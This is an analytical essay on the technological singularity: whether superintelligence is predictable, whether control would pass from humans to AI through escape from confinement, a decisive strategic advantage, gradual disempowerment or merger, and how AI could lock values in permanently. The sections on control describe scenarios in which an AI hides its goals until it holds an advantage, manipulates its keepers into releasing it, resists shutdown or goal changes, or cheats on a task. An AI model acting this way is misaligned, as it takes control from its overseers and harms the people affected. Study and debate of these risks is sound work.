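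Arbital uses a thought experiment to separate predicting an opponent's moves from predicting the outcome of a game. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using exactly the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue. In any position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a much better chance against RandomBlue. You expect this difference because you know that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, which your forecasts of single moves don't capture.

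A surprising move also means something different from each program. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you are in more trouble than you realized. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just picked a bad one at random.

So being unable to predict an agent's actions doesn't mean we can't predict anything important about it. But chess makes prediction unusually easy, because the programmers chose Deep Blue's goal and the rules limit what can happen on the board. If nobody knew what a superintelligence wanted, we could conclude by the same reasoning only that it would probably get it. If two equally capable superintelligences wanted incompatible things, we couldn't predict which would succeed.

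### Limits, competition and useful means

Some predictions don't depend on knowing what a superintelligence wants. The safest come from physics, because a superintelligence might discover that our present physics is mistaken but couldn't change the laws themselves. If no signal can travel faster than light, a superintelligence on Earth that sends a question to the nearest star beyond the Sun must wait about eight and a half years for an answer. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable. In 1998 he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's examples of clear goals that would still be unattainable.

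Competition also makes behaviour more predictable. If many AI systems compete for the same energy and computing power, those that use what they have to get more will end up with most of it. Economists and biologists make predictions like this about firms and animals without knowing what any one of them will do next. This prediction applies only when there are rivals, because a system with no competitors could use its resources for anything.

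Other predictions concern means that are useful for almost any goal. For example, a machine will do better if nobody switches it off, whether it was built to cure diseases or to count grains of sand. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this argument into the instrumental convergence thesis.

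Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. We might recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. We would then be more certain of the builders' methods than of their goals.

These tendencies have exceptions. A system built to do one small job and then shut down has little use for extra resources. The tendencies are also not enough to predict much of what people would want to know, such as whether a machine that needs more energy would buy it or take it.

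### Hanson's society of emulated minds

Hanson later tried to forecast one such world in detail. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that people learn to make "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, before they can build human-level AI in any other way. He then uses ordinary economics and social science to work out what would follow.

Once a trained em exists, copying it is cheap. Employers can have as many copies of the best workers as they want, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are then copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they spend most of their waking hours working. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The ems live in a few very dense cities, in an economy that doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, so those who have investments live on them.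 Hanson expects this era to last perhaps only a year or two by the calendar.

The book is good evidence that people can reason about such a world, because critics can dispute each step of its argument. For example, governments might forbid employers to copy workers freely, and wages might then stay high.

But it doesn't test Vinge's harder case, which is minds of a better kind than ours. In a September 1998 message to the same discussion, Vinge pointed out that uploads, another name for emulated minds, would in their most conservative form only run faster, without becoming a better kind of mind. Hanson can apply what we know about human psychology to ems because they have human minds. His forecast is much less informative about minds that are better than human.

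His starting assumption also looks unlikely to come true. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI built by other methods is already proving famous conjectures. The forecast could still be right about what would happen if ems came first, but we may never find out.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper considered predictions of this "if X, then Y" kind typical of science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he contrasted them with unconditional prophecies of the form "Y will happen". Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. Human history is neither, so he thought the astronomers' success gave no reason to expect that anyone could prophesy revolutions.

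In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to show by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. As Richard McDonough (2021) explains the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. He couldn't have known what later generations would learn about farming and population control.

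If Popper is right, every society that makes discoveries has faced a wall like Vinge's, and only its distance changes. Suppose forecasters can usually foresee the effects of about thirty years of research at today's pace. If AI makes research ten times as fast, that research takes three years, so they can see only three years ahead. This would explain why science-fiction writers felt the wall getting closer.

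Popper held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, and this limit would also apply to a superintelligence. It might foresee everything humans would ever have discovered, but not what it would discover itself.

Hanson (1998) made a related point in *Re: The Singularity*, an email sent a few weeks before Vinge's replies. Prediction gets harder the further ahead we look, whatever date we start from, but the claim that we can't see past one special date is much stronger. Hanson came to think he and Vinge really disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, because faster minds would make faster progress. Hanson doubted this, since progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred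 thousand years even though human brains ran no faster.

Popper's proof is weaker than he thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have yet, which doesn't prove that there will be any.

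Still, it is very likely that there will be, and the weak form of Vinge's claim requires only that. People can also foresee a discovery in outline. Early in the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

Popper didn't hold the strong form, since he allowed that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. Because the future is unpredictable, he advised reforming society piecemeal, pursuing one goal at a time so that people can notice unintended effects and correct them. This works only if people find mistakes while there is still time to fix them, which is less likely when forecasters can predict three years ahead instead of thirty.

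### Maxwell's singular points

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about singularities in human affairs in 1873, long before von Neumann. In an essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he used the term "singular points" for situations in which influences too small for any finite being to take into account can have results of the greatest importance. His examples included a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside, the spark that sets fire to a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". When someone stands on a watershed, an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys they go down into, and prediction becomes impossible.

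For Maxwell, the outcome is unpredictable because it depends on something too small to measure. This reason has nothing to do with intelligence, and it holds even if the walker is simple and both valleys are well mapped.

This kind of unpredictability makes present action matter more. Nobody can predict which way a balanced rock will fall if left alone, but anyone can push it. Transpolitica concludes that people need to act before the singularity passes beyond human influence. Vinge similarly wrote in 1993 that small things trigger even the largest avalanche and that humans are free to set the initial conditions, but he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

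To choose how to influence the transition, we need at least a rough idea of where each course would lead, for instance that one would end in disaster. If the strong form of the claim were true, and nothing beyond the singularity could be predicted, we wouldn't know even that, and our great influence would be useless. Vinge didn't act as if the strong form were true. He told the 1998 commentators that if the transition is slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

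### The form that survives

None of these objections refutes the weak form, and Hanson accepted something close to it. The strong form fails as a general claim, but it could still be true in an important special case. If nobody knows what goals the most powerful AI systems will have, we can't use physics and instrumental convergence to predict whether those systems will treat people well. How much we can predict therefore depends partly on how well the builders understand and control the systems' goals.

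Even if the strong form were entirely true, it would not mean that nothing happens after the singularity, because unpredictability only limits what people can know beforehand. People before the industrial revolution, which some writers count as an earlier singularity, could not have foreseen railways or trade unions, but both came, and historians have written about them.

The black hole comparison can hide this difference. Events continue inside the horizon even though outsiders never learn of them. According to general relativity, an astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. In 1998 Vinge explained that he chose the word "singularity" partly to suggest that simple models break down at some point and people then need a more complicated account. That leaves a future to describe, even if nobody living before the singularity can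 describe it yet.

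## Whether control would pass from humans to another agent

Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" assumes that its builders will have to ask the machine how to control it. But they could trust its answer only if it was already docile.

Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. The complaint was a little unfair, because Good had written in his 1959 report that the explosion might lead to utopia or "to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

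In 1951, Alan Turing considered machines that were more intelligent than people but still under their control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his suggestion that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, Turing thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

### Four changes that could come separately

The claim that control would pass to another agent usually combines four ideas, each of which could be true without the others: something other than humans decides what happens, the change is sudden, a single agent ends up in charge, and nobody can undo it.

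Machines could take over decisions gradually and reversibly if, over thirty years, thousands of competing companies came to rely on many different AI systems and any company could still return to human decision-makers. A revolution can suddenly transfer power from some people to others, who may lose it in a counter-revolution. A world federation would put a single body in charge, but countries might join it one at a time and their voters might later dissolve it. A few hundred human families could gain permanent control by slowly acquiring so much land and so many weapons that nobody could ever remove them.

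Vinge expected a sudden change "beyond any hope of control". He thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would say they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He left open whether a single agent would be involved. If networked computers were everywhere by then, he wrote, it might seem as if all our artifacts had woken up together.

### From intelligence to control

The comparison with rabbits doesn't prove much, because rabbits didn't build humans and had no say in what humans would want. People who build an AI system choose how to train it and can test it before letting it do anything important.

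The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using physical confinement or built-in rules so that people could safely examine and use what superhuman machines produced. Vinge argued that confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Within a few years, or a few minutes for the masters, he thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to their release.

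Thinking fast isn't enough to free Vinge's prisoner, because his masters still have to read his advice and decide to follow it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the prisoner might get out, because his masters would think the advice served their interests.

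He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. If he is right, people could lose control even if no machine escaped confinement.

Intelligence is also not the same as power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money. Intelligence arguably counts too, but a genius in a cell with no money and no visitors can't do much with it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate, which has little to do with his strategic ability.

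An AI system needs either somebody to give it access to money, computers or machinery, or a way to take them. Anyone who argues that humans would lose control has to explain how the system would get these things. A superintelligence might earn money, break into computers or talk people into helping, but it would need some initial access to do any of these.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that modern people can alter the planet's climate and our distant ancestors could not, although there are few biological differences between us. The difference came from knowledge and technology. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence automatically leads to power, since for humans it took tens of thousands of years. But AI could start with everything people have already invented.

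A more capable agent can also serve a less capable one. People hire lawyers who know far more law than they do, and a chess program will play whenever its owner likes. The chess program is easy to control because it was built only to play chess. The lawyer may have other goals, but wants to be paid, and the client can hire someone else or complain to the authorities. So the less capable party can stay in charge if the other one has suitable goals, as Good hoped, or still depends on it for something, as with Turing's switch.

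Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent agents to absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. Whether he is right depends on how the agents would get that power.

### A sudden takeover by one system

In the best-known scenario, a single AI system gets so far ahead that it can take control of the world. Researchers call a lead of this size a "decisive strategic advantage".

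An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same pace, but one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. A system with hidden goals might behave well until it had such an advantage, then use it before anyone else caught up.

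The result would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom thinks a singleton could plausibly emerge if a breakthrough in AI gave one agency a decisive lead, because that agency could use its better technology to stop others from catching up.

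Besides a machine, Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. If the owners of an AI company used an obedient superintelligence to rule the world, almost everyone would lose control to other people. A machine singleton might be hard to notice, because it could leave daily life alone and enforce only a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons.

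In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the growth of human societies from bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organizations. A slowly formed world government would also count as a singleton, so this isn't a forecast of an AI takeover.

The sudden route has some weak points. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries, especially nation states, can match the capabilities of leading AI systems within months. At today's pace, that would keep anyone from getting far ahead, but if capability doubled every month, a lag of months would be too long. It is also unclear what a system 64 times as capable could do. A superintelligence might design a weapon in an afternoon but still need a year to build the factory, and its opponents would have their current weapons during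 that year.

A successful takeover would be hard to reverse. A country with a disastrous government can fall behind its neighbours, lose people to emigration or be invaded, and its citizens can see that others live better. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because it would control the whole world and nobody would be outside it. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last for ever, which would be an extreme case of lock-in.

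### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does the work instead, the systems no longer need people, and people become less able to steer them.

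In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. When AI can do that work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers and close human oversight loses business to companies that don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, so what they want has less effect on what companies produce.

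Wages may be a poor warning sign that humans are losing control, because they could rise for a while even as people become less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Ideas and customs have also needed human minds to spread, so a culture that badly harmed its own community tended to die out with it. AI systems can now also pass on cultural patterns. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce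 it.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil money instead of taxes often listen less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most revenue comes from AI companies. Automated police and surveillance would also make it much harder to protest or revolt.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on shares or a basic income, but make fewer of the important decisions over time. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford what they need to survive. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

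Using one of these systems to fix another could create a new problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would rely on a state that no longer relied on them. Such a gradual loss of control would include no moment when people obviously had to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and as the work of many agents, without a single defining event.

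The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a government can keep serving its people after it finds another source of income. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and staff the police. No country has yet had a government that did not need its people at all, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave.

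The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks that in these scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas historically people have organized against technologies and changed how others used them. He also expects people to react to what they believe is coming, as customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail. His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, whether or not one is close.

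This is a fair criticism of how smooth the story is, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. A general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers, so opposition of the kind Jedlička describes would have to come early.

The gradual and sudden routes could also combine. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people give up control partially and voluntarily at first, and that the handover then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. In that case, people would already have put an AI system in charge of the resources it needed for a takeover, so it wouldn't have to escape or steal anything to get them.

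### Merger

Kurzweil thinks control would not pass to another agent, because humans will themselves become the superintelligence. He expects people to add artificial parts to their minds until most of their thinking happens outside the biological brain, and he counts the result as human.

Vinge also hoped for this outcome, though he questioned what a greatly enlarged mind would share with the person it used to be. He granted that it would be "everything the original was", and vastly more.

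Merging with machines may not be enough to keep humans in control. If a person's artificial part starts out equal in capacity to the biological brain and doubles every year, then after ten years the brain supplies less than a tenth of one percent of the total. The original person would still be present, but might have only about as much influence as one voter in a town of a thousand.

Growing up is a more comforting comparison. Adults know and want things that would have meant nothing to them at five, and nobody thinks a stranger has taken over. But adults don't carry out the plans they had at five, so even if Kurzweil is right that the enlarged mind is still the same person, the wishes people have today might no longer determine what happens.

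Merging with machines also does little for people who don't do it. In the most benign outcome Vinge could imagine, they might appear to be masters of "godlike slaves" without necessarily being in control. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge suspected that a machine designed from scratch might even be kinder than an enhanced human, because human minds evolved to treat competition as deadly.

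Competition might also make a merger of humans and machines temporary. In 1993 Vinge suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments to see what they could achieve together. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the human on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the computer. If the same happened in business or war, the biological part of a merged mind would mostly slow it down, and purely artificial minds would have the advantage.

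### The case that people stay in charge

Kapoor and Narayanan think control will stay with people and institutions. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world a great deal. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute the argument that greater capability gives AI systems power, which then leads to loss of control. They would rather limit the systems' power, while many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power and try to give those systems safe goals instead.

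"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes many of its methods for controlling AI from existing engineering. Designers can limit an AI system to the data and tools it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can test it before and during use, and operators can watch for unusual behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every action, because either the person will approve actions without checking them or the system will lose out to competitors that skip the step. They predict that as machines take over other work, more and more human jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it, much as factory workers now supervise machinery.

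In a companion piece from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that controlling AI without aligning its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Self-improvement doesn't change their view much, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, such as legal authority, which it can't give itself by rewriting its own code.

AI agents in use in 2026 partly fit this picture. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so the engineers added safeguards and ran the task again. Much of the human work had apparently gone into specifying the task and controlling the agents, as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted.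 But one of the safeguards was another AI agent assigned to detect and prevent cheating, and people who use AI to supervise AI also have to know whether the supervisor is working.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses driverless taxis to explain why giving a system more autonomy reduces human control. The passenger chooses the destination, but the car has to decide how to avoid an accident before it could consult anyone. People thus control only the goal, not the means. This works well for a taxi because the goal is simple and it is obvious whether the car has arrived.

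Keeping control of AI agents is harder when the work is research. For Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), researchers observed how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory. They examined audits after the work, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting the agent's task and permissions beforehand. All three were necessary, but each had limits. For example, audits come too late to prevent mistakes, and agents act so fast across so many systems that a small error can spread before anyone intervenes. These are largely the methods Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. People in the laboratory could use them, but control took more effort and knowledge than "not particularly hard" suggests.

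People can also hand over work to AI quickly, as Anthropic did within five months in its own AI research. This is weak evidence about the rest of the economy, because an AI company is likely to adopt AI faster than a hospital or a ministry. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, a loss of control would matter most in AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect market forces to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is plausible while AI is unreliable. As AI becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes, a company gains less from checking its work, so its incentive to keep control weakens. The incentive is also weak when the mistakes harm people outside the company.

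The two sides may sometimes be describing the same future. According to *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan has described in an interview a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive in that position might be free to overrule the AI but lose money nearly every time she did. Competitors who never overruled theirs would do better, and eventually her board would expect her to stop overruling hers. A human would still formally run the company, but Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

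*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies and harder to control. Kapoor and Narayanan ask what will come after the world of advanced AI they describe, and answer, "We do not know." Their argument is therefore better evidence that people can keep control for now than that they always will.

### Those who welcome a handover

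Some people would be happy for machines to take over. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. In 2014 he had said he hoped people were not just a bootloader for superintelligence.

Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace humans. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. Taken literally, the bootloader metaphor leaves open whether humans would survive, since a bootloader stays on the disk after it runs. But it does suggest that humans would no longer control what happens afterwards.

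Others want AI to govern on behalf of people who are still alive. Plan A is the preferred future in "AI 2040", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. As Torres describes it, people first make sure that superintelligent systems are trustworthy and then willingly give them all the power. Scott Alexander, who helped develop Plan A, wrote in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

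There is a reasonable case for giving AI systems control if they are trustworthy. They might prevent wars and govern more fairly than people do, and Bostrom lists avoiding arms races among the advantages of a good singleton. But people would have to judge the systems trustworthy before giving them power, and a mistake might be impossible to correct because nobody could force a system to give the power back, though a truly benevolent one might do so when asked.

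Torres argues that supporters of such plans haven't thought through the transition. Torres writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion don't want superintelligence to take over. This is an exaggeration, but Torres is probably right that few people share the vision and that many wouldn't change their minds if they heard more about it. Torres hypothesizes that a small group that tried to hand the world to machines could meet fierce resistance, perhaps even war, but personally supports only debate and persuasion.

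The objection that people would resist handing over control is strongest when the handover is announced. People who would fight a plan to put machines in charge of the world may still let an AI system choose their investments, screen their job applicants and draft their laws, without ever being asked whether they want it to govern.

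## What it would mean for history to end

A world in which AI systems drafted the laws and chose the investments would still have births, quarrels and perhaps wars. Some people would say that its history had ended and others that it was busier than ever. Both could be right, because people mean at least five different things by the end of history:

- Events stop. Nothing more happens that could count as history, because nobody is left to do anything.
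- Humans stop being the authors of events. Plenty still happens, but human decisions no longer have much effect on it.
- The story passes out of reach. Events continue, but people could not make sense of them even with a full account in front of them.
- People settle the argument over how to live. They stop fighting about which kind of society is best because one kind satisfies them.
- Change becomes impossible. Some values or institutions become fixed for an extremely long time, and nobody inside the society can alter them. This is lock-in.

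When Vinge wrote that the human era would end, he mostly meant that humans would no longer direct events. The idea that humans could not understand history after that point is stronger than his claim that they could not predict it, because it means they could not make sense of events even after they happened.

### Hegel, Kojève and Fukuyama

The idea of a settled argument is much older than the singularity. According to *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man* (Moyn, 2026), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel was the first to give secular history an overall meaning and an ultimate goal. In *The End of History?* (1989), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama credits Hegel with the idea that humanity passes through stages of consciousness, each with its own form of society: tribal, slave-owning, theocratic and finally democratic-egalitarian. Such a series can have a last stage,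 so history in Hegel's sense can end while human life continues.

Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, argued that people are driven from one stage of history to the next by the desire to have others recognize their worth. Some will risk their lives for it. If two of them fight and one gives in for fear of death, the loser becomes a slave and the winner a master. But the master gains little, because the only person who recognizes him is someone whose opinion he doesn't respect. Neither is satisfied, and the same dissatisfaction recurs in every later society that ranks some people below others. The struggle ends only when citizens recognize one another as equals.

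Kojève believed that this principle had already won in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at the battle of Jena, and that it only had to spread to the rest of the world. After the Second World War he became a trade negotiator for the French government, which fit his view that only administration was left.

Fukuyama identified the final stage as liberal democracy with a market economy. Ten years later he restated the argument in *The end of history?* (The Independent, 1999). He defines history as the progressive evolution of political and economic institutions and argues that two forces drive it. Natural science makes economic modernization possible, and the struggle for recognition creates demand for a political system that recognizes universal human rights.

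Fukuyama never claimed that events would stop. Even deBoer grants this in *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now*, although he thinks human history as a whole counts against the thesis. But news can hardly refute it. In an afterword to his book, Fukuyama (2006) described underlying forces that should leave more democracy at the end of the process than at the beginning. Fifty years of democratic decline would be compatible with that, since nobody knows how much of the process is left. Fukuyama hasn't given up the thesis. On November 19, Dalmia (2026) published a conversation with him titled *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*.

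### Why a singularity would restart this kind of history

In 1999 Fukuyama wrote that only one of his hundreds of commentators had identified the true weakness of his argument, which is that history cannot end while science continues, because science drives history. He was thinking mainly of biotechnology. He argued that earlier attempts to create a new kind of human being had failed because human nature resisted them, but that biotechnology might succeed. If it did, he wrote, "we shall have abolished human beings as such", and a post-human history would begin.

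Fukuyama has since made clear that the technology need not alter human nature. In a 2025 interview with Joe Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said that political forms will keep changing as long as technology does. Industrialization concentrated power in the nineteenth century because it required large-scale production. The internet spread information and power so widely that people no longer share a set of facts, and he finds it hard to imagine how democracy works without one.

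If he is right, a singularity would reopen the argument over how to live. Liberalism and democracy both assume that people are equal, and he told Walker that this assumption would not survive if people came to accept that there were different categories of human being. He thinks wealthy families might separate themselves genetically from everyone else, which would lead to calls for different classes of rights. Minds far beyond any human's would raise the same issue more sharply, whether they were machines or enhanced people.

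Fukuyama's recent comments on AI are mostly about who makes decisions. In RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), he wrote that he had come to better appreciate the technology's real dangers, beginning with misuse such as faked videos and cyberattacks. The podcast *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* treats AI as an existential threat and warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines. He suspects that this will eventually include decisions about life and death. In Aarhus University's *People that live in a democracy need to understand a little bit* (2026), he said the greatest fear is inequality within and between countries, and added that the effects are still unknown.

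Fukuyama is much less impressed by superintelligence itself. In a podcast for the magazine Persuasion, he argued that it is unlikely to bring explosive economic growth, because growth needs many inputs besides intelligence. Nor does he expect a superintelligence to settle the argument by working out a better political order. Local circumstances limit what is possible in politics, so a policy that works in China may fail in India, or work in only some Indian states. He thinks good political systems evolve by trial and error. This objection is reasonable if the machine reasons from first principles, but weaker if it could run the trials itself.

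### Stent's golden age

If science drives history, the most direct way for history to end is for science to stop. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, predicted something like this in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), for reasons that did not involve superintelligence. He thought progress undermines itself. Many sciences have a limited number of important discoveries to make, and he believed his own field had already made most of them. He also thought the wealth that progress brings removes the hardship that once made people ambitious. Stent saw the hippies as an early sign of this. He compared the future to Polynesia, where he thought an easy life had turned restless seafarers into contented islanders.

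His timing was poor, because within a few years of the book biologists had learned to cut and splice DNA, and his field took off again. Wealth has not made people stop striving, either. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the economic problem might be solved and people would work no more than fifteen hours a week. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024), in *The End of History?*, find that he was right about rising living standards but far off about leisure. Fukuyama made a similar point to Walker when he asked what makes a billionaire get up in the morning. In his view, no level of wealth makes people decide that they have enough.

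Vinge pictured a world without a singularity as a golden age in which progress ends, and he noted that this was very close to Stent's picture. He added that Stent had named greater-than-human intelligence as a development that would be enough to invalidate his own projections. Such minds might make discoveries in fields where humans had run out of ideas, and comfort would not necessarily make them lazy.

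But they might also reach the end of science sooner. Philosophers who write about the far future use the term "technological maturity" for the point when a civilization has discovered essentially everything it could discover. A superintelligence could pass Stent's plateau and then, perhaps within decades, reach a much higher one. The technology available by then would include whatever its owners needed to stay in charge.

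### How values could become permanent

Regimes have always tried to make their values last, but none has done so permanently, because rulers die, their children disagree with them, officials disobey and neighbours invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove all these obstacles, so that an institution might competently pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. The philosopher Will MacAskill summarizes and extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

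An AI model is a long string of bits, so whoever keeps it can protect it from errors by storing several copies, comparing them periodically and correcting any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and every bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A single copy would have about 16 million errors by the next check. With three copies, an error would survive only if the same bit flipped in at least two of them, so about 48 errors would remain. With five copies, an error would survive about once in 6,000 checks, and with seven, about once in 1.8 billion.

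These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A war or a hacker could damage them all at once, so the keeper has to store them far apart and guard them separately. A bigger difficulty is that preserving the bits doesn't preserve an agreed interpretation. If a government has an AI enforce a constitution, the AI's understanding of the text may drift as it learns about a changing world. The proposed solution is to reload the original version now and then and ask whether it approves. MacAskill compares this to the Supreme Court conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

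The example works poorly because Hamilton and Madison soon disagreed about what the Constitution allowed. In December 1790, less than two years after it came into force, Hamilton proposed a national bank, and two months later Madison argued in Congress that the bank was unconstitutional. An original AI might not disagree with itself in this way, but it would know only what its successors chose to tell it about the new world.

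A government could also give the AI control of the army and police, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building robots that don't. These enforcers would not grow old, and if their makers had aligned them well, they would never refuse an order. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with computer copies of his own mind, or with AIs trained to imitate him very closely.

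A regime like that would be safe from most conspiracies but very vulnerable to any mistake Stalin was prone to make. If every guard has the same mind, an argument or trick that works on one works on all of them. The regime could use guards with different minds, but then it would have to keep them loyal to one another, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. It also depends on an AI that reliably keeps the goal it was given, which nobody can build yet. Anyone who tries anyway may make permanent a goal that nobody intended.

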